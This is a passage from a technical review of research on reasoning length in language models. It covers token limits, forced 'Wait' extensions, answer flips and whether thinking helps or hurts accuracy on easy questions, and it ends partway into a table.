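The retrained model's finished answers were almost eight points more accurate because it failed to finish the harder problems. When *ThinkBit* compared the two models only on problems that both had finished at least once, that lead disappeared. The retrained model was then half a point behind, well within the margin of error.

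Neither the finished runs nor those stopped at the token limit are representative of all runs, so it is safer to include every question in the total and also report the share of runs that finished.

### Limits without a forced answer

Without forced answers, only the formula's first term remains, and thinking can appear to harm a model that thinks for a long time when the model has only run out of tokens.

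This probably happened to the smallest model in *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested models on 1,500 alerts from a telescope that scans the sky for changes, with 300 alerts in each of five classes, such as supernova, asteroid and false alarm. Models had to classify each alert using three small images and a list of measurements. They could write up to 20,000 tokens with thinking on and 2,048 with it off, and a reply without a readable answer counted as wrong.

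Five models ran in both modes. The last two columns describe the runs with thinking on.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Readable replies | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.3% | 8.4% | 317 | 16,623 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.5% | 26.7% | 967 | 11,822 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0% | 44.3% | 1,500 | 5,171 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.7% | 51.1% | 1,500 | 2,557 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 60.6% | 1,500 | 806 |

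Chen and colleagues mark the 4B model's thinking runs as truncated, but they also suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends heavily on a model's size. The table fits that explanation, but it fits a simpler one equally well, which is that some models often failed to produce a readable answer. The two models with this problem are the same two that gained little or nothing from thinking.

A rough correction is to replace each missing answer with a random guess, which would be right 20% of the time with five classes. Doing this for the 1,183 missing answers would raise the 4B model's score with thinking on to about 24.2%. Doing the same for the 133 unreadable replies with thinking off would raise that score to 24.1%. This correction removes the apparent loss of 14 points without assuming that the model had learned anything from its unfinished reasoning.

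Leaving out the unreadable replies overcorrects. The 4B model was right in just under 40% of its readable replies with thinking on and about 24% with thinking off. The standard errors that Chen and colleagues report imply that 114 of the 317 readable thinking replies were about variable stars, a class that made up only a fifth of the alerts. The model classified 98% of those correctly and did very badly on the other classes. With the five classes weighted equally, accuracy was 24.1% with thinking and 24.5% without, so the apparent benefit came from which replies were readable.

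The 35B model's gain from thinking appears only in the corrected scores. If random guesses replaced its missing answers, it would score 33.8% with thinking on and 25.7% with it off. This 8-point gain is close to those of the three larger models, which ranged from 7.4 to 11.7 points. Among readable replies, with the classes weighted equally, the gap is wider, at 38.9% to 25.1%, but this probably overstates the benefit of thinking, because the model may have finished the easier alerts within each class.

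Model size may still matter, since the 4B model shows no benefit from thinking under either correction. But the evidence that thinking made that model worse comes almost entirely from the 20,000-token limit.

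## Forcing a model to keep thinking

A model usually stops reasoning because it has reached an answer. Forced extension makes it continue past that point, unlike a token limit, which cuts its reasoning short. The extra reasoning can correct a wrong answer or replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### What "Wait" added in s1

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the method in January 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Gemini model, then tested whether the resulting model, s1-32B, would improve by thinking longer. On AIME 2024, adding "Wait" raised its score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems.

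They also tested whether it mattered which word was added. The program blocked the model's first two attempts to stop and added a different word each time, or none.

| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, the model stops by itself | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Two extensions, no added word | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Two extensions with "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
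| Two extensions with "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Two extensions with "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Making the model reason longer without adding a word lowered two of the three scores, so length alone didn't help. Adding "Wait" worked best, but it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem. On MATH-500, where the model was already right 93% of the time, none of the added words raised the score.

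The gains on AIME levelled off at six extensions. Extending the model's thinking too many times could also send it into repetitive loops. s1-32B was trained on written examples, and Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether a model trained by reinforcement learning would gain more.

### A rise and then a long fall

In June 2025, *Does Thinking More always Help?* tested much longer extensions and found that accuracy rose at first, then fell. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, answered the 1,320 grade-school problems in GSM8K. When it stopped on its own, it averaged 385 thinking tokens and scored 82.2%. With "Wait" added, accuracy rose to 87.3% at an average of 1,100 tokens, then fell steadily to 70.3% at 15,980. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose 1.5 points from its normal 83.2%, then fell to 78.3% at about 16,000 tokens. Two larger distilled models, with 7 and 8 billion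 parameters, showed the same rise and fall.

The paper explains the curve by growing variance. It pictures the model's possible answers as a bell curve along a line. A second bell curve gives the reward for each answer and is highest at the right one. If d is the distance between the centres of the two curves and V is the sum of their variances, the model's average reward is

$$\text{average reward} = \frac{e^{-d^2/(2V)}}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}$$

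If the model's curve is narrow and centred away from the right answer, widening it raises the average reward at first, because more of the curve overlaps with the right answer. Once V exceeds d², most of the added spread falls away from the right answer and the average reward drops. If the curve is already centred close to the right answer, any widening lowers the average reward.

According to this account, each "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied. To test this, the researchers sampled several answers after each extension and measured their entropy. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 with normal thinking to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose only from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy was improving, then reached 3.0 as accuracy fell.

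The paper's explanation fits the fall in accuracy better than the rise. The early rise from 82.2% to 87.3% means about 67 more problems solved, probably because the model was correcting real mistakes. The paper calls this gain an illusion produced by randomness, but random variation would rarely produce the correct number for a word problem. The entropy figures are also puzzling. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 2.79 corresponds to about 16 equally likely answers per question, yet more than 70% of the answers were still right. The measure may have counted differences in wording as well as in the answer itself.

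With a budget of 16,000 tokens, making separate attempts and taking a majority vote raised GSM8K accuracy about 10 points above normal thinking, while repeatedly extending a single chain of thought lowered it by about 12 points.

### Best lengths and flips

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, combined extension with a token limit so that every run had the same length. They tested limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens on s1-32B and on DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, which they call R1-32B. Their AIME questions were the 60 from 2024 and 2025.

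| Thinking tokens | R1-32B, AIME | s1-32B, AIME | R1-32B, GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 48.2% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | 53.1% |

The late decline is small compared with the earlier gains. For R1-32B on AIME, it is 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60.

On MATH-500, the best length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 7,500 for the hardest. These figures reflect both interventions. At 7,500 tokens, the model has probably been forced to continue for thousands of tokens on an easy problem, but may only just have had room to finish a hard one.

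The researchers also tracked how individual answers changed from one length to the next, with a change from wrong to right called a helpful flip and a change from right to wrong a harmful flip. In one counting problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had reasoned that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198.

For R1-32B on AIME, the paper reports 0.22 harmful flips per helpful flip at 1,000 tokens, 1.09 at 7,000 and 7.55 at 16,000. For s1-32B, harmful flips began to outnumber helpful ones at about 5,000 tokens. On MATH-500, this happened at 2,000 tokens for the two easiest difficulty levels and at 8,000 for the hardest.

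The sizes of these ratios aren't reliable, because the underlying counts contradict the accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens onward, the paper reports 61 harmful flips and 43 helpful ones. That would mean 18 fewer right answers out of 60, but accuracy rose by 1.1 points between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Each count is also supposed to cover all flips from a given length up to 16,000 tokens, yet the number of harmful flips grows as that range gets shorter, which is impossible.

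### When extension pays

The effect of flips on accuracy is simple to work out. Suppose a model gets a share a of the questions right when it stops by itself. Extending its reasoning corrects a share w of the wrong answers and spoils a share r of the right ones. The wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so the net change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)w - ar$$

With hypothetical rates of w = 0.10 and r = 0.02, the model is five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong.

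| Starting accuracy | Gained | Lost | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.60 × 0.10 = 6.0 points | 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.8 points | +5.2 points |
| 95% | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 points | 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9 points | −1.4 points |

The same model with the same rates gains on the hard set and loses on the easy one, because the easy set has few wrong answers left to correct. Setting Δ to zero gives the starting accuracy at which extension breaks even:

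$$a = \frac{w}{w+r}$$

Here it is 0.10/0.12, or about 83%.

If w is close to zero, the break-even point is too, and the change in accuracy is roughly −ar. Extension then lowers accuracy on any set where the model gets a fair share of answers right. This can happen on an easy set if the few errors come from something that rechecking can't fix, such as a missing fact. On questions far beyond the model's ability, w is also near zero, but so is a, so accuracy can't fall much.

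The formula also applies to the GSM8K experiment, where accuracy fell from a peak of 87.3% to 70.3%. At least 19% of the answers that were right at the peak must have become wrong, and more if the model also corrected some wrong answers.

If the rates are constant, repeated extension moves accuracy towards the break-even point. In the invented example, accuracy rises towards 83% on a set that starts at 40% and falls towards 83% on one that starts at 95%. Accuracy can rise and then fall only if the rates change as the reasoning gets longer or the set mixes different kinds of questions. Both are plausible. Early extensions may correct the errors that are easy to find, which lowers w for later extensions, and quick gains on hard questions can hide a slow loss on easy ones.

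The ratio of harmful to helpful flips also depends on the starting accuracy. With the invented rates, it is 0.13 on the set that starts at 40% and 3.8 on the set that starts at 95%. The crossover would therefore come earlier on easy MATH-500 problems even if r were the same at every level, so it is not evidence that the model is more likely to abandon its answer to an easy problem than to a hard one.

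### Does the same thing happen without forcing?

Training data rarely contains a long series of "Waits", so the decline could come from the unnatural text rather than from the length. *When More Thinking Hurts* compares forced runs with 312 runs in which R1-32B wrote more than 8,000 tokens without forcing. Between the 8,000–10,000 and 12,000–16,000 token ranges, accuracy fell from 52.1% to 47.3% in the natural runs and from 52.4% to 48.2% in the forced runs. Beyond 10,000 tokens, there were 1.31 harmful flips per helpful flip in the natural runs and 1.42 in the forced runs. The paper concludes that forcing did not cause the decline.

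The similarity is weak evidence, because the long natural runs were mostly on harder problems. The scores are also hard to believe. The paper's figures imply an accuracy of about 55% across all 560 natural runs on AIME and MATH-500, but Muennighoff and colleagues list 94.3% on MATH-500 for DeepSeek's 32B distilled model. That would give about 84% overall even if the model had failed every AIME problem.

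A better test follows the same runs over time. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) let models reason without forcing them to continue. Every 512 tokens, they copied the run and made the copy answer, while the original continued undisturbed. They then split the change in accuracy among unfinished runs into the part due to changed answers in runs that were still going and the part due to runs finishing and leaving the group.

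The table gives the changes on the harder MATH-500 levels between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy among unfinished runs | Due to changed answers | Due to runs finishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
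| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In every model, the answers got better as the runs continued. In the first four models, accuracy among unfinished runs fell only because runs with right answers tended to finish early. The forced experiments count every question at every length, so a fall in accuracy there means that the answers got worse. Hu and colleagues describe the rise and fall of accuracy with length as a consistent finding, but they cite studies of forced and natural reasoning together, and the pattern can have different causes in each.

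Natural reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Zhou, Rong and Lin found 379 points at which the 1.5B model already had the correct answer, and continued from each four times. The continuations ended in a wrong answer 3.6% of the time, and all of these errors came from 31 of the points. Forcing the model to keep thinking appears to do more damage. In the 2025 experiment, the same model's score on MATH-500 fell from 83.2% to 78.3%, so it lost at least 5.9% of its right answers, and more if it also corrected some wrong ones.

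Zhou, Rong and Lin also inserted a misleading sentence at 90 of these points. It began with "Wait" and contained a claim that there was an error, followed by a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, only 32.2% of its answers were right. When it could continue thinking and stop by itself, 93.6% were right, compared with 94.4% without the sentence. One piece of unnatural text therefore did little lasting harm. The damage in the forced experiments more likely comes from repeatedly preventing the model from stopping.

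### Why some estimates of the harm are higher

Two other 2026 studies of natural reasoning report much larger losses. They compare the final answer with the best answer available along the way, which can be identified only with the answer key.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of six models at many positions and sampled 16 answers at each. On average, accuracy at the end of the reasoning was 9.0 points lower than at the best position in the same run. The gap was 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 17.0 on GPQA.

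Much of this gap could be luck. If the true chance of a right answer were 50% at each of 30 points in a run, then with 16 answers per point, the highest-scoring point would typically show about 75%. The method would report a loss of 25 percentage points even though nothing had changed. This problem is worst where models are unsure of their answers, which may partly explain the high figure for GPQA. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, but among those that changed it, decreases became more common relative to increases.

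*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) mostly tested models that reason about images. Models sometimes reached a correct answer and then abandoned it, and stopping each run at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. Some of the abandoned answers may have been lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Luck can't explain all of them, though, because the rate of such losses was higher on open-ended questions (24%), where lucky guesses are harder, than on multiple choice (11%).

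Zhou, Rong and Lin found that stopping at the best checkpoint would have added only 1.8 points for their 1.5B model and 2.5 for their 7B model. They checked the answer less often, and their mathematics problems had no pictures that the models could misread. In practice, a stopping rule could not achieve even these small gains, because it would not have the answer key.

### Shorter attempts at the same question

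When a model answers the same question many times, its shorter attempts tend to be right more often. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 answers per question from four models. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, with average thinking tokens in brackets. The researchers left out attempts that never finished thinking.

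| Model | Shortest attempt | Random attempt | Longest attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

The longest attempts are clearly the worst. The advantage of the shortest attempt over a random one is less consistent. For DeepSeek-R1, almost all of that advantage comes from one competition with 30 problems. On the other two competitions and on GPQA, the difference is less than a point.

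*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) found that the shortest attempt is often not the most accurate. The study ranked ten attempts per question by length, for two 1.5B models on two sets of mathematics problems. The shortest attempts were the most accurate in one of the four combinations of model and problem set, the second-shortest in two, and the fourth-shortest in the other.

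The model still determines the length in these comparisons, so a long attempt may result from an early mistake. Muennighoff and colleagues saw signs of this when they resampled s1-32B until its reasoning was below a chosen length. On one problem, the attempt under 4,000 tokens used the right method from the start, while the one under 8,000 backtracked repeatedly and got the answer wrong. Hassid and colleagues found that in mathematics, DeepSeek-R1's wrong attempts averaged 323 words associated with backtracking, such as "wait" and "however", compared with 188 in its correct ones.

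So the finding supports choosing a short attempt when several are available, but it doesn't show that cutting a long attempt short would have made its answer correct. It also doesn't mean that hard questions need little reasoning, since DeepSeek-R1's correct answers averaged 13,000 tokens on the easiest third of the mathematics questions and 23,000 on the hardest third.

### Forced extension in newer models

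Extending a model's reasoning should help most when the model has stopped too early, which irrelevant text in the prompt can cause. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages of Shakespeare before olympiad problems. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning shrank from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. The models mostly cut the checking that normally follows a first answer. A forced instruction to wait and check everything again improved two models' results, although such checks worked less well when the irrelevant text was still in the prompt.

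Extension did much less for a model that had been trained to reason briefly. *Budget Internalization* trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, then added "Wait" up to four times to its finished reasoning. With a 64,000-token limit, these additions gained nothing on AIME, 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 points on programming problems. The original model, without this training, improved on AIME from 34.2% with a 16,000-token limit to 78.8% with 64,000, mainly because many more of its runs could finish. A model may therefore need long reasoning to solve a problem and still gain nothing from being forced to continue after it stops.

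This result only partly answers the question that Muennighoff and colleagues left open about reinforcement learning, because it comes from one small model with an unusually tight training limit. The long decline on GSM8K appeared in distilled models with at most 8 billion parameters, and *When More Thinking Hurts* used 32B models. None of these experiments forced a leading closed model to keep thinking.

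Newer and larger models may lose fewer correct answers. Zhou, Rong and Lin found that Qwen3.5-2B reached a correct answer and later lost it in 1.9% of its runs. The older 1.5B model did so in 3.4%, but on harder problems. In Guan and colleagues' results, the average loss was 13.4 points for the 7B distilled model and 8.9 for the 32B, though lucky peaks affect these figures too.

The break-even formula applies to a model of any size, but w and r have to be measured on that model. The best thinking length doesn't transfer between models, so a peak at 1,100 tokens in a 1.5B model doesn't show where a current model should stop. On grade-school mathematics, a current model has little to gain from extended thinking, whatever its values of w and r. Qwen3.5-27B scores 98.0% on GSM8K without thinking, so it could gain at most two percentage points.

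## Easy questions with thinking on and off

Critics of reasoning models claim that, on easy questions, thinking wastes tokens because the model would have been right without it, and lowers accuracy because the model abandons correct answers. People call both problems "overthinking", but a model can waste tokens without losing accuracy, for example by working out 2 + 3 a dozen times and still answering 5. Evidence of wasted tokens therefore doesn't show that thinking lowers accuracy.

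The first claim goes back to December 2024, when *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) counted the separate solutions in each output of two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. Most outputs contained two to four solutions to the same problem, and one QwQ output contained 13. Both models tended to write more solutions on the easier sets of mathematics problems, and the extra solutions added little to accuracy. This is good evidence of waste, but it leaves the second claim open, because testing for harm requires the same model's answers without the thinking.

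### A test with an easy half and a hard half

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on a large scale in *OptimalThinkingBench*, a two-part test released in August and revised in October.

The easy half contains 1,327 general questions from 72 subjects and 133 of the easiest problems in the MATH competition set. A typical question is how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. Llama-4-Maverick, a model without a thinking mode, wrote the general questions and their answers. It then answered each question eight times, and the researchers kept only the questions for which all eight answers matched.

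The hard half has 550 puzzles of 11 types, such as mazes and chess-knight swaps, and 60 competition mathematics problems. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the types of problem on which a tiny Qwen3 model with thinking on clearly outperformed the largest Qwen3 model with thinking off.

Results on the two halves of the test differ partly because of how the questions were chosen. The easy half leaves out most questions that need long reasoning, and the hard half includes only tasks on which thinking had already helped. The test can't show how often thinking helps on the questions people actually ask, but it is useful for comparing the same model with thinking on and off.

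The score for the easy half charges for thinking tokens. For a question that takes T thinking tokens, it comes to

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\ 1 - \dfrac{T}{1000}\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer scores 1 with no thinking, 0.75 after 250 thinking tokens, and 0 after 1,000. Reply tokens don't count, so a model with thinking off can reason in its reply without losing points. The overall result is the harmonic mean of this score and plain accuracy on the hard half, so it stays low if either is low.

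Aggarwal and colleagues list 33 models, counting the two modes of a hybrid model separately. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 71.1%. The list includes six hybrid models, which are the most informative because both modes use the same weights.

| Model | Easy half, thinking off | Easy half, thinking on | Thinking tokens | Easy-half score, thinking on | Hard half, off | Hard half, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
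| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 | 20.6 | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 | 16.3 | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.7% | 98.3% | 1,373 | 21.3 | 14.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% | 97.9% | 1,415 | 16.9 | 14.9% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 | 14.6 | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 | 71.3 | 32.1% | 58.3% |

With thinking off, each model's score on the easy half is practically the same as its accuracy. Turning thinking on raises Qwen3-235B's accuracy but lowers its score from 96.7 to 14.6, entirely because the score penalizes token use.

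All six models were more accurate on the easy half with thinking on. The gains look small because the models already answered most of these questions correctly with thinking off, but thinking removed between 43% and 73% of the remaining errors. Whether that is worth about 1,500 tokens per question depends on how much a mistake matters to the user, so a fixed penalty that reaches its maximum at 1,000 tokens can't determine this for everyone.

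Even so, models do a lot of unnecessary thinking on easy questions. Adding irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions lengthened the Qwen3 models' thinking by about 42 tokens per option. Questions with numerical answers led to much more thinking than others, even when they only asked for a simple fact. When Aggarwal and colleagues told the Qwen3 models not to overthink, the models used 23% fewer thinking tokens on the easy half and their average accuracy stayed at 96.7%, so at least that much of the thinking had been unnecessary.

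### Qwen3 by type of answer

For the general questions in the easy half, Aggarwal and colleagues also broke down the effect of thinking by answer type. The table gives accuracy with thinking on minus accuracy with thinking off, in percentage points.

| Answer required | 1.7B model | 8B model | 14B model | 32B model | 235B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | +2.2 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
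| Number | +4.5 | +2.3 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Short answer | +4.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Long answer | +3.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Average | +3.7 | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Thirteen of the twenty differences are positive, six are negative and one is zero. The largest loss is 1.1 points, which is three to four questions out of roughly 330. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that there is "limited evidence" that overthinking significantly harms these models, and the table supports this conclusion.

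These gains are smaller than those on the whole easy half. The published totals are consistent only if the 133 mathematics problems together count as much as the 1,327 general questions, which would put Qwen3-8B's gain on mathematics at about 3.5 points. So thinking still helped a little on easy mathematics, but it made almost no difference on general knowledge for models of 8 billion parameters or more.

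An average effect near zero can hide losses on particular questions. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 128 answers per model to find questions on which the thinking model was reliably worse. On a question about which pop star is known for "Thank U, Next", the model considered Ariana Grande, the correct answer, but after a long series of doubts answered Lady Gaga. On a question about which layer of the atmosphere protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, it began with the ozone layer, then reasoned that this is only part of the stratosphere and answered the stratosphere, which counted as wrong. Thinking clearly did harm in the first case, but the second error was due in large part to the wording of the question.

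### A real loss on palindromes

The best evidence of harm in a recent model comes from *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), which tested open models on small operations with letters, such as counting the characters in a string. In one task, the model had to decide whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome, and half of them were. Qwen3.6-27B did this task with thinking on and off, after seeing zero, one or four worked examples.

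| Worked examples | Thinking off | Thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

The loss with four examples is much too large to be chance. Larni and colleagues' statistics imply that turning thinking on changed the model's answers from right to wrong for 55 strings and from wrong to right for only two. Nearly all the loss was on real palindromes. The model recognised 363 of the 400 with thinking off and 309 with it on, and it hardly ever mistook another string for a palindrome in either mode. Unfinished runs don't explain the loss, because every reply contained a readable answer.

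In the first row, where the model had no examples, thinking helped by 3.6 points. That doesn't fit Larni and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning disturbs a model on tasks it has already mastered. The examples seem to be part of the cause. Each paired a question with its answer, which may have led the model to commit to an answer early even with thinking on, though nobody has tested this.

Thinking lowered accuracy on some letter tasks but not all. With four examples, the same model's accuracy rose from 98.0% to 100% at counting characters, and fell from 32.8% to 29.8% at finding the number of edits that turn one string into another. Average accuracy across all six tasks fell from 70.3% to 69.0%, mostly because of the palindromes.

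Gemma 4 31B, the other model that could be run with thinking on or off, scored almost the same in both modes. Larni and colleagues take this to mean that thinking made no difference. But their table lists zero thinking tokens for Gemma with thinking on, so the model may not have been thinking in that mode either.

### Trick questions

The losses in *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) look larger but are less meaningful. Tang wrote 100 questions that most adults should get right in seconds but that invite a wrong first answer. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away to get a boat repaired. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock.

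With thinking on, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7 points lower on questions about common physics misconceptions, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.0 points lower on questions that depend on the scope of a word. Tang calls this an "overthinking paradox", in which the first intuition is right but deliberation leads to a wrong answer.

However, each of the 20 categories has only five questions. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its totals are out of 300, which means three runs per question. Each category score is therefore based on 15 answers, and 26.7 points equals four answers, which could come from two questions.

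Thinking also affected the two models differently. On the word-scope questions, where Claude lost 20.0 points, GPT-5.4 gained 13.3. Among the categories whose changes Tang lists, only one got worse for both models, by a single answer each. Some gains were as large as the losses, including 26.7 and 33.3 points on questions about what a speaker really means. Over the whole test, thinking raised GPT-5.4 from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 77.3% to 80.3%, so BrainBench is, if anything, weak evidence that thinking helps on trick questions.

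### Word senses

Much larger samples show small effects. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,861 items, each with a word in a sentence and a list of the word's dictionary senses, and asked which sense was intended. Most people do this without noticing when they read.

| Model | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
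| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | 94.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 77.0% | 84.3% |

Turning thinking on changed accuracy by more than a point only for GPT-5 Nano, the weakest model. GPT-5.5 gained 0.6 points, or about 29 items, while its cost more than doubled, from $5,040 to $10,700 per million items. Grok and Claude Sonnet 5 had even smaller losses, and differences of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. More reasoning may also be unable to fix some of the remaining errors, since expert lexicographers often disagreed about the hardest items.

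Philippov and colleagues also ran Gemma 4 31B with thinking off, which is not the same as low effort. The model scored 92.4% with thinking off and 93.4% with it on, which cost about ten times as much.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), a study of theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe), also found that more reasoning effort made no significant difference on two of its simpler tests. It attributes the harm it found elsewhere to highly complex questions, whereas the usual claim is that overthinking does harm on easy ones.

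When researchers ran the same model with thinking on and off, thinking almost always wasted tokens on easy questions but rarely reduced accuracy. It usually raised the average score for a whole test slightly or left it about the same. Qwen3.6-27B lost 1.3 points on SyntaxBench, the only whole-test loss above half a point. Even on the easy questions that Aggarwal and colleagues designed to expose overthinking, all six hybrid models were more accurate with thinking on.

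### Easy for whom?

These studies use "easy" in different senses. Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, use two of them in one paper. Their DUMB500 is a set of 500 handwritten questions that are trivial for people. Elsewhere they define a question's difficulty as the share of a model's answers to it that are wrong:

$$D = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{answers sampled}}$$

A question can be easy for people but hard for a model that answers without thinking. Tang meant his questions to be effortless for people, although he has not measured how well people do on them. Without thinking, GPT-5.4 got 29% of its answers wrong, which left many errors that thinking could correct.

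Models that wrote more tokens were no more accurate than the rest on DUMB500's mathematics questions, and they scored lower on its chat, programming and writing tasks. This is poor evidence that thinking hurts performance, because it compares different models rather than one model with thinking on and off. The scoring of the chat and writing tasks also rewards conciseness, so long answers lose marks even when they are right.

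Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* how much the effect of thinking depends on the model. They had three small Qwen3 models pick the better reply in each pair, once with thinking on and once with it off. Guessing would score 50%.

| Items | Qwen3-0.6B, off → on | Qwen3-1.7B, off → on | Qwen3-4B, off → on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
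| Hard chat | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

All three models answered the same ordinary chat items. Thinking added 19 points for the smallest model, 6.5 for the middle one and one for the largest, the 4B model, which was already right 95% of the time. Testing only the 4B model would suggest that these questions are too easy to need thinking. The hard chat items were too hard for the smallest model even with thinking, and it scored near chance in both modes. The 4B model gained the most on the reasoning items and almost as much on hard chat.

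A third sense of "easy" is that a question needs few steps. Recalling who sang a song involves no steps that a model could usefully write down, so thinking can't help much whether or not the model knows the answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking models with ordinary chat models and found that the thinking models did better because they made fewer mistakes or recovered from them better. When neither kind made a detectable mistake, both were right 96% to 99% of the time. The chat models did better on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, which the researchers attributed to the test rewarding pattern recognition over computation. But the chat models scored only 58.4%, so these questions were not easy for them. The two kinds of model also differ in ways other than thinking, so the differences in their scores may not be due to thinking alone.

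The model's own error rate is the most useful of the three measures for deciding whether to turn thinking on. Thinking can't raise accuracy by more than this rate, and by the break-even formula for forced extension, a small risk of changing right answers to wrong ones matters more when there are few wrong answers to correct. The number of steps helps to predict whether thinking can correct those errors. How easy a question looks to a person is a poor guide to both the error rate and the number of steps.

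Nobody knows the error rate on a new question in advance. Aggarwal and colleagues tried a router, a separate model that reads each question and turns thinking on only if the question looks complex. Averaged over the Qwen3 models, the router cut thinking on the easy half from 1,544 tokens to 876, so more than half of the unneeded thinking remained. It also sent some hard questions to the wrong mode, and accuracy on the hard half fell from 45.9% to 41.7%.

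## How the kinds of mistakes change

A model can score about the same with thinking on or off but make different mistakes, and some mistakes are harder to find than others. A program that won't compile fails at once, while one with faulty logic may run for months and give wrong numbers.

### One coding model in two modes

*IndustryCode* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programming tasks taken from industry and sorted the failures of one model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.6, by type. The model scored 24.4% on the smaller tasks ("sub-problems") with thinking off and 27.7% with it on.

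| Kind of failure | Thinking off | Thinking on |
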